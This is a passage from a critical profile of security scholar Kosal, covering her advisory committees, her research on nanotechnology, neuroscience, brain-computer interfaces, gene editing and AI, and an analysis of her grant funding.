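Kosal was in residence at the laboratory for a year, until June 2023, and her appointment was due to continue until 2025. During that year she briefed officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, on how clean energy and climate change might affect the spread of nuclear weapons. She lists no courses at Georgia Tech between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2023, which is consistent with her year at the laboratory. Neither her Georgia Tech profile nor her EBRC biography mentions the laboratory,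 so the appointment may have ended on schedule.

Both mention that she became editor-in-chief of *Politics and the Life Sciences*, a Cambridge University Press journal, in January 2017, but neither gives an end date. Kosal dates her editorship to 2017–2020 and has been on the editorial board since. Early in her term she edited an online collection on chemical weapons and wrote its introduction. The journal published none of the refereed articles she lists while she was editor, but it published two of them after she stepped down.

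### Chemical terrorism again

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the US government, largely through committees of volunteer experts. Kosal reviewed two of their reports on biological threats, in 2017 and 2019, before she began serving on the committees that write such reports.

Congress required the study of chemical terrorism in its defense authorization act for 2021, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Chemical Terrorism Threats Report* (2024). It was the last of three, after reports on biological terrorism and on nuclear and radiological terrorism, according to Mauroni's *Addressing Chemical Terrorism*. Kosal sat on the biological committee before becoming vice-chair of the chemical one. She says she was lead author of three of the report's seven chapters, which covered identifying threats, the method for assessing strategies,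 and the overall findings and recommendations. She and four other members also worked on a classified annex.

The committee looked for gaps in how the government identifies, prevents, counters, responds to and budgets for chemical attacks. US strategy had shifted from terrorism toward competition with powers such as China and Russia. The National Academies' *New Reports Evaluate U.S. Readiness to Prevent, Counter, and Respond to Threats* summarizes the committee's warning that the government should not lose its existing ability to counter terrorism in the process. The committee found that terrorists had done more harm with chemicals than with biological or radiological weapons, much as Kosal had argued in 2005.

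The number of dangerous chemicals is vast and growing, so the government cannot prepare for each one and has to set priorities. The committee recommended that officials reassess the risks once a new strategy is in place, then draw up budgets to match. The National Academies also recommended using WMD budgets to encourage moving promising research into operational use.

This is more orderly than letting counterterrorism funding dwindle because attention has moved elsewhere. But it depends on the risk assessment being independent enough to challenge the strategy. If officials assume from the start that rival states matter most, their assessment may just give them a better-documented reason to cut that funding.

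Kosal was due to brief four congressional committees on 12 and 13 June 2024. An advance version was public by 18 June, though Georgia Tech's *Nunn School's Kosal Joins NASEM Committee on Army's Technological Preparedness* (2025) gives July as the release date. It is unclear whether the government has acted on the recommendations. Mauroni, who writes about how the Pentagon carries out its WMD policies, complains that senior leaders consistently show little concern for the subject.

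That October she joined an experts' group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The group met to recommend legislation that would reduce the risks of chemical terrorism and proliferation.

### Can the Army avoid surprise?

By January 2025 Kosal had joined another National Academies committee, which examined whether the Army's research would protect it from technological surprise. The Army paid for the study. The committee's report, *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), lists her as one of twelve members but does not identify who wrote each part.

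The committee concluded that the Army cannot rule out surprise, but that steps to prevent it would also reduce its effects. It particularly emphasized scenario planning, the approach Kosal had used in her 2007 workshop on nanotechnology. The committee found that the Army already did a fair amount of this kind of thinking but did not connect the results or regularly use them when deciding what research to fund. The results of any such exercise, including Kosal's, could be neglected in the same way.

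The members tested the Army's main research programs against a large set of scenarios. They judged the programs sufficient for the futures the Army expects and proposed more scenarios to help it think about futures it does not expect.

In some fields, private companies appeared to be spending orders of magnitude more than the Army. The National Academies therefore recommended reviewing each project to decide where the Army should keep funding early research and where it should instead adopt what companies had developed. They also suggested that the Army rehearse its response to a technological surprise, much as soldiers rehearse an operation.

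The committee's other main complaint was that Army organizations passed work along to one another without really collaborating. Some of its evidence came from more than 30 advertisements for science and technology jobs. Fewer than 10% listed collaboration as a desired skill, and none listed it as a duty. The advertisements are relevant to the committee's recommendation that the Army recruit people for their ability to collaborate, though they are a poor guide to how scientists behave once hired.

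## Research directions and the grants behind them

At Georgia Tech, Kosal studies how new technologies change international security and which policies could slow their misuse. According to her Georgia Tech profile, having the most advanced military no longer guarantees safety, because more states and private groups can get dangerous dual-use technology. Her stated aim is to develop a framework for judging the effects of new technologies rather than to forecast specific inventions. She has worked on nanotechnology, neuroscience, gene editing and artificial intelligence.

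The profile also mentions finding policies "to enable US dominance," a goal that can conflict with slowing misuse. Rules that keep a technology from spreading can also hold back American laboratories, and racing to be first can push rivals to speed up.

### Nanotechnology

In 2009 and 2010 Kosal gave conference papers asking whether there would be an "AQ Khan of nanotechnology." Khan was the Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The comparison is useful partly because it shows how the two cases differ. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts, which governments could put on a list and watch for. Nanotechnology ranges from drug carriers to coatings, so listing what to control is much harder.

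In her 2014 chapter on nanotechnology and biological weapons, Kosal argues that the security risks of nanotechnology had received too little attention compared with those of other technologies. She concedes that its misuse may be harder to picture in the near term than misuse of biotechnology, but says it was becoming a more real possibility as products left the laboratory.

Two small grants paid for some of this work. In November 2007, the intelligence agencies' research arm gave her $10,084 to develop a method for distinguishing offensive from defensive uses of nanotechnology. A Navy-funded program on countering WMD later awarded her $125,743 to study military applications of nanotechnology from May 2012 to August 2013. That study probably led to *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, a 90-page report that the Naval Postgraduate School issued in January 2015. She also wrote roughly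 a quarter of a 2014 report for the school on nanotechnology in a globalized world.

Kosal wrote about nanotechnology for a wider audience in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* in 2010 and an article on existential threats in 2019. Her students studied nanotechnology in Iran, Russia and China. Their work fits her broader question, since the same material may matter more or less depending on who is developing it and why.

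### Asking the neuroscientists

In *Security implications and governance of cognitive neuroscience* (2015), Kosal and her doctoral student Jonathan Huang asked scientists what they thought of the military uses of their work. Policy papers often make assumptions about these views. Kosal and Huang compiled a list of researchers from US university websites, emailed 1,990 of them in the summer of 2009, and received 209 usable responses. They call the survey ethnographic because they wanted to understand a research community's culture, but it was an online questionnaire.

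Only 18% of respondents considered their work directly related to military technology. About a third of them saw no dual-use potential in their work, while about a third of the other respondents saw some in theirs. Kosal and Huang suggest that some scientists regard defense technology and dual-use technology as different things. That is plausible, but a third of 18% is only about 12 people, even if all 209 respondents answered the question.

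Only 13% of the scientists surveyed thought that terrorists or a state program could misuse their own research, but 48% thought this of their colleagues' research. To test for self-serving bias, Kosal and Huang scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They averaged three questions about a respondent's own work and three about other people's, then subtracted the first average from the second. Someone who averaged −1 for their own work and 0 for other people's would score +1. That was the most common score, and 85% of respondents scored 0, +1 or +2. They conclude that there was no strong self-serving bias.

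They are right that the gap does not prove bias, because each person was comparing one laboratory with a whole field. If one project in ten could be misused and every scientist knew this, 90% would correctly say that their own work was safe, and all of them would correctly say that somebody else's was not. By that reasoning, the 48% figure is too low. If 13% of scientists can see how someone might misuse their own work, there is probably some risk in the field, yet 31% of respondents saw no potential for terrorists or states to misuse any of it.

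Few had thought about security when publishing. When asked whether they had considered the security implications of their own papers, 89% said no. More than three-quarters rejected any obligation to withhold findings with dual-use potential. They were also lukewarm about most forms of oversight:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| National code of conduct | about 44% | 25% | about a third |
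| National research advisory board | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Ethics board to monitor publications | 9% | 60% | almost a third |

Kosal and Huang therefore recommend some self-regulation over rigid top-down rules. They acknowledge that a code of conduct depends on scientists recognizing a risk, and 25 to 30% of respondents saw none in anyone's research. Scientists who had attended more discussions of ethics at conferences were more likely to support a code. Those discussions may have persuaded them, or people who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to attend.

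Kosal and Huang's advice on funding is less convincing. They suggest that framing military investment in strictly defensive terms could align scientists' interests with the government's. About 35% of their respondents had received money from the Defense Department. Most (77%) would accept its money for defensive research, but 53% would refuse it for offensive research. Yet the framing doesn't change what the research can do, and Kosal herself later argued, in a 2019 chapter with J. W. Stayton, that emerging technologies may blur the line between offensive and defensive weapons. If so, a scientist who takes the money for defensive work may end up contributing to the offensive work they wanted to avoid.

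The authors acknowledge that only about 11% of those they contacted responded to the survey, that the sample was not random, and that the answers were six years old at publication. People interested in security may have been more willing to respond, in which case awareness across the field was even lower than the survey suggests.

### Predicting who adopts brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that lets the brain communicate with a machine, such as a prosthetic arm or a keyboard. Some BCIs only read brain activity, while others also stimulate neurons. The most precise ones require surgery. Consumer headsets sit on the scalp and get a much noisier signal, because blinking or moving the head disturbs it.

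In *Neurotechnology and international security* (2023), Kosal and Putney tried to predict whether the United States or China would be first to adopt brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) widely, in both commercial and military use. The paper is closer to forecasting than most of Kosal's work, although it concerns who will use a technology that already exists. Kosal and Putney think the order matters because the first country to adopt BCIs may set the legal and ethical norms for them, and because people who use foreign devices may be giving away data about their brains.

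One of their scenarios, set in 2040, shows why securing military BCIs may not be enough to protect the pilots who use them. A country's drone pilots fly with well-protected military BCIs, but they also use civilian BCIs that can alter mood and focus. An enemy hacks the civilian devices during a battle, making the pilots drowsy, nauseated and stressed, and their side loses drones and a crewed plane.

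To make the forecast, Kosal and Putney compared the two countries on several indicators. The main ones were:

| Indicator | United States | China | Country favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned funding for the national brain project | $6 billion, 2013–2025 | $1 billion, 2016–2030 | United States |
| BCI market | North America had about 40% of 2019 revenue | Asia-Pacific expected to grow fastest | United States, for now |
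| BCI patents filed since 2010 | 87,324 | 82,356 | Nearly even |
| Brain project's goals | Basic research and medicine | Understanding the brain, medicine and brain-machine technology | China |
| Government | Priorities can change with elections | Can require adoption | China |
| Monkeys in research breeding colonies | About 30,000–40,000 | About 300,000 | China |

Developers generally test implants on monkeys before trying them on people. The United States imported roughly 60 to 80% of its research monkeys from China, so China had some control over its rival's supply.

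Public attitudes are another indicator. In a Pew Research Center survey, 69% of Americans said brain-computer interfaces worried them, and 66% would not want one to enhance their brain. Kosal and Putney expect less resistance in China, based on studies that link national culture to the adoption of mobile phones and other technologies. They use Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which are national scores for traits such as individualism that drew on surveys of IBM employees. Office workers' descriptions of their values are weak evidence of whether soldiers will accept a device that reads their brain activity.

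Kosal and Putney conclude that China is likely to be the first to adopt brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) widely. Their list of indicators is useful, but their method for choosing between them is weak. One hypothesis is that the United States will lead if the indicators favoring it matter more, and the other is the same for China. Kosal and Putney acknowledge that they cannot use data to model how much each indicator matters, because widespread adoption has not happened yet. Instead, they use early reports of BCI use to decide which hypothesis is more likely, and infer from this which indicators matter. But if they base the forecast on the early reports, the indicators mostly explain it after the fact.

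The funding comparison also doesn't show which country spends more on BCIs. Of the $1.9 billion the US project had awarded in grants, only about $21.2 million, or 1.1%, was directly for BCIs. There is no equivalent figure for China, which could be spending more on them despite its much smaller total budget.

### Gene editing

CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, lets researchers change DNA at a chosen point more easily than older methods did. Kosal's 2021 article on it in the *Nonproliferation Review* concerns both proliferation and strategic stability, a situation in which rival powers have little reason to strike first. These are separate problems because a gene-editing program in one country could alarm its rivals even if the technology never spread further.

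In 2016 Kosal spoke about strategic stability and biotechnology at a symposium on export controls and joined an FBI working group on the same controls. In May 2021 she finished a 26-page report for the Army Research Laboratory on what synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes, could do for the Army. She was therefore writing about the dangers of biotechnology while advising the Army on how to benefit from it. This is a concrete example of the tension between her two aims, but it isn't improper, and someone who knows what a technology can do may be better at spotting how it could go wrong.

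Kosal also wanted biologists and engineers to learn about policy before they had to deal with it at work. In 2011 she and Robert Butera, an electrical engineer, won $34,000 from Georgia Tech to develop curricula on biotechnology and security. Georgia Tech's *Kosal funded for biotechnology and security curricula development work* describes plans for a certificate program, with on-the-job training at national laboratories, government agencies and companies. Kosal's list of courses since then includes several on WMD and on science and international affairs, but none specifically on biotechnology.

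### Artificial intelligence

Kosal's work on AI began later. In December 2019 she spoke in Moscow on AI and strategic stability, at unofficial talks between American and Russian experts on reducing nuclear risks. Her 2021 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, in a volume she edited on weapons proliferation, separates the technical, political, rhetorical and security factors in the debate over AI. Treating rhetoric as a separate factor makes sense in this field because a government may react as much to a rival's claims about its AI as to the AI's capabilities.

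In February 2024 Kosal submitted an article on AI, WMD proliferation and hype to the *Nonproliferation Review*. It was under review that May, and it is unclear whether the journal published it. Others have since taken up the subject. *Revolution or Evolution?*, a 2026 study by the Vienna disarmament center VCDNP, funded by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, concludes that AI has not yet revolutionized WMD proliferation but that the changing threat needs careful attention.

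In spring 2024, Kosal was also one of four US experts on chemical and biological security chosen to review an evaluation of large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The evaluation covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Their review was for a report to the National Security Council. A chemist can be especially useful in this kind of review because a chatbot's instructions may sound convincing to most people and still fail in a laboratory.

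Her largest AI project by budget began in April 2024. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, awarded $999,994 to a team led by Courtney Crooks of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm. The team wanted to find out how people and AI systems could work together when they have too much information and too little time, as in combat.

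According to Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Researcher Joins DoD-Funded Team to Explore Military AI-Human Teams* (2024), part of the project was to create a human digital twin, a digital version of an operator that can help human teammates perform better. In a hypothetical case, a twin that modeled how much an operator could handle might predict that they were about to miss something, and the AI could then hold back less urgent messages. The researchers planned to model a human-AI team and measure how well skilled operators could work with it. They hoped the results would also be useful in disaster response and public health.

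Kosal's job was to contribute her knowledge of emerging technology in national security and help solve the legal and ethical problems. She said the team wanted trustworthy, human-centered AI that complied with international law. Achieving that could be difficult even if the twin worked well. If an AI holds back a message that would have stopped an attack on civilians, someone has to decide whether the operator, the commander or the designer is responsible.

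Her share of the award was $59,811, or 6%. The project was due to end in September 2025. Georgia Tech announced it in May 2024, a month after it started, so the announcement describes what the team hoped to do and contains no results.

### What the grants add up to

The awards that Kosal lists as PI since joining Georgia Tech total about $2.08 million. Less than a seventh of that was for research and curriculum projects:

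| Award or group of awards | Face value | Kosal's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting Army, Navy and Air Force fellows | $948,783 | $948,783 |
| Work for Savannah River National Laboratory | up to $843,000 | up to $843,000 |
| Five research and curriculum projects | $285,827 | $279,027 |
| **Total as PI** | **$2,077,610** | **$2,070,810** |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency project on why adversaries seek WMD | $689,497 | $181,196 |
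| DARPA project on human-AI teams | $999,994 | $59,811 |
| Two seed grants, on electricity infrastructure and on clean energy and proliferation | $76,000 | $23,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,843,101** | **$2,334,817** |

(She also lists smaller contributions to other projects, with shares worth $38,642 and €10,820.)

The face value is the amount the funder agreed to provide for the whole project. Kosal's share is the part credited to her, not her pay. On the DARPA project, the face value exceeds her share by more than $940,000. Her 80% share of the curriculum project with Butera is $27,200.

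Neither column shows how much anyone spent. The Savannah River figure is the maximum for three years of work, and Kosal was in residence at the laboratory for only one. If the laboratory had spent a third of that, her total as PI would fall to about $1.52 million. Some of the fellowship contracts were still running when she compiled the list in 2024, and the Air Force's was due to last until July 2027.

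The Defense Threat Reduction Agency provided the largest research sum credited to her. From 2009 to 2013 she worked with C. S. Deo, a mechanical engineer, and S. Dhongde, an economist, to model how social and economic conditions influence adversaries' intent to acquire, spread and use WMD. She had earlier raised the question of motive about attacks on chemical plants. In August 2010 three of her master's students presented related work at an agency conference, including an analysis of the chlorine bombs in Iraq.

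Kosal received two of her smaller research awards in 2008. The Army Research Office provided $91,000 for a project on strategy in emerging basic sciences, and the defense contractor SAIC paid $25,000 for five months of work toward a "unified field theory" that would predict nuclear proliferation.

Apart from $25,000 from SAIC and $34,000 from Georgia Tech, all the money she won as principal investigator came from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies' research arm or the Energy Department's laboratory. These organizations are the most likely to use her advice, but they also have an interest in which questions she asks. It is easier to persuade the Pentagon to fund a study of who will adopt brain-computer interfaces first than a study of whether its own neuroscience program might start a race.

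On large scientific projects, Kosal usually has a small share as the security specialist. In May 2024 she had a 2% share in a pending $1.9 million proposal to the National Science Foundation on engineered tissue. She also had two proposals pending with BioMADE, a Defense Department-backed institute for manufacturing with biology, where she had served on the executive committee for safety, security and social responsibility since 2021:

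- A $700,000 project with Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota on the security and safety of manufacturing with cell-free systems, which use the machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. Kosal's share would be $109,943.
- A $699,082 project with the company Cosmic Eats on using microbes to produce food where resources are scarce. Her share would be $83,245.

The first was further along. The sponsor had said on 23 April that it intended to fund the project, and Georgia Tech was negotiating the contract.
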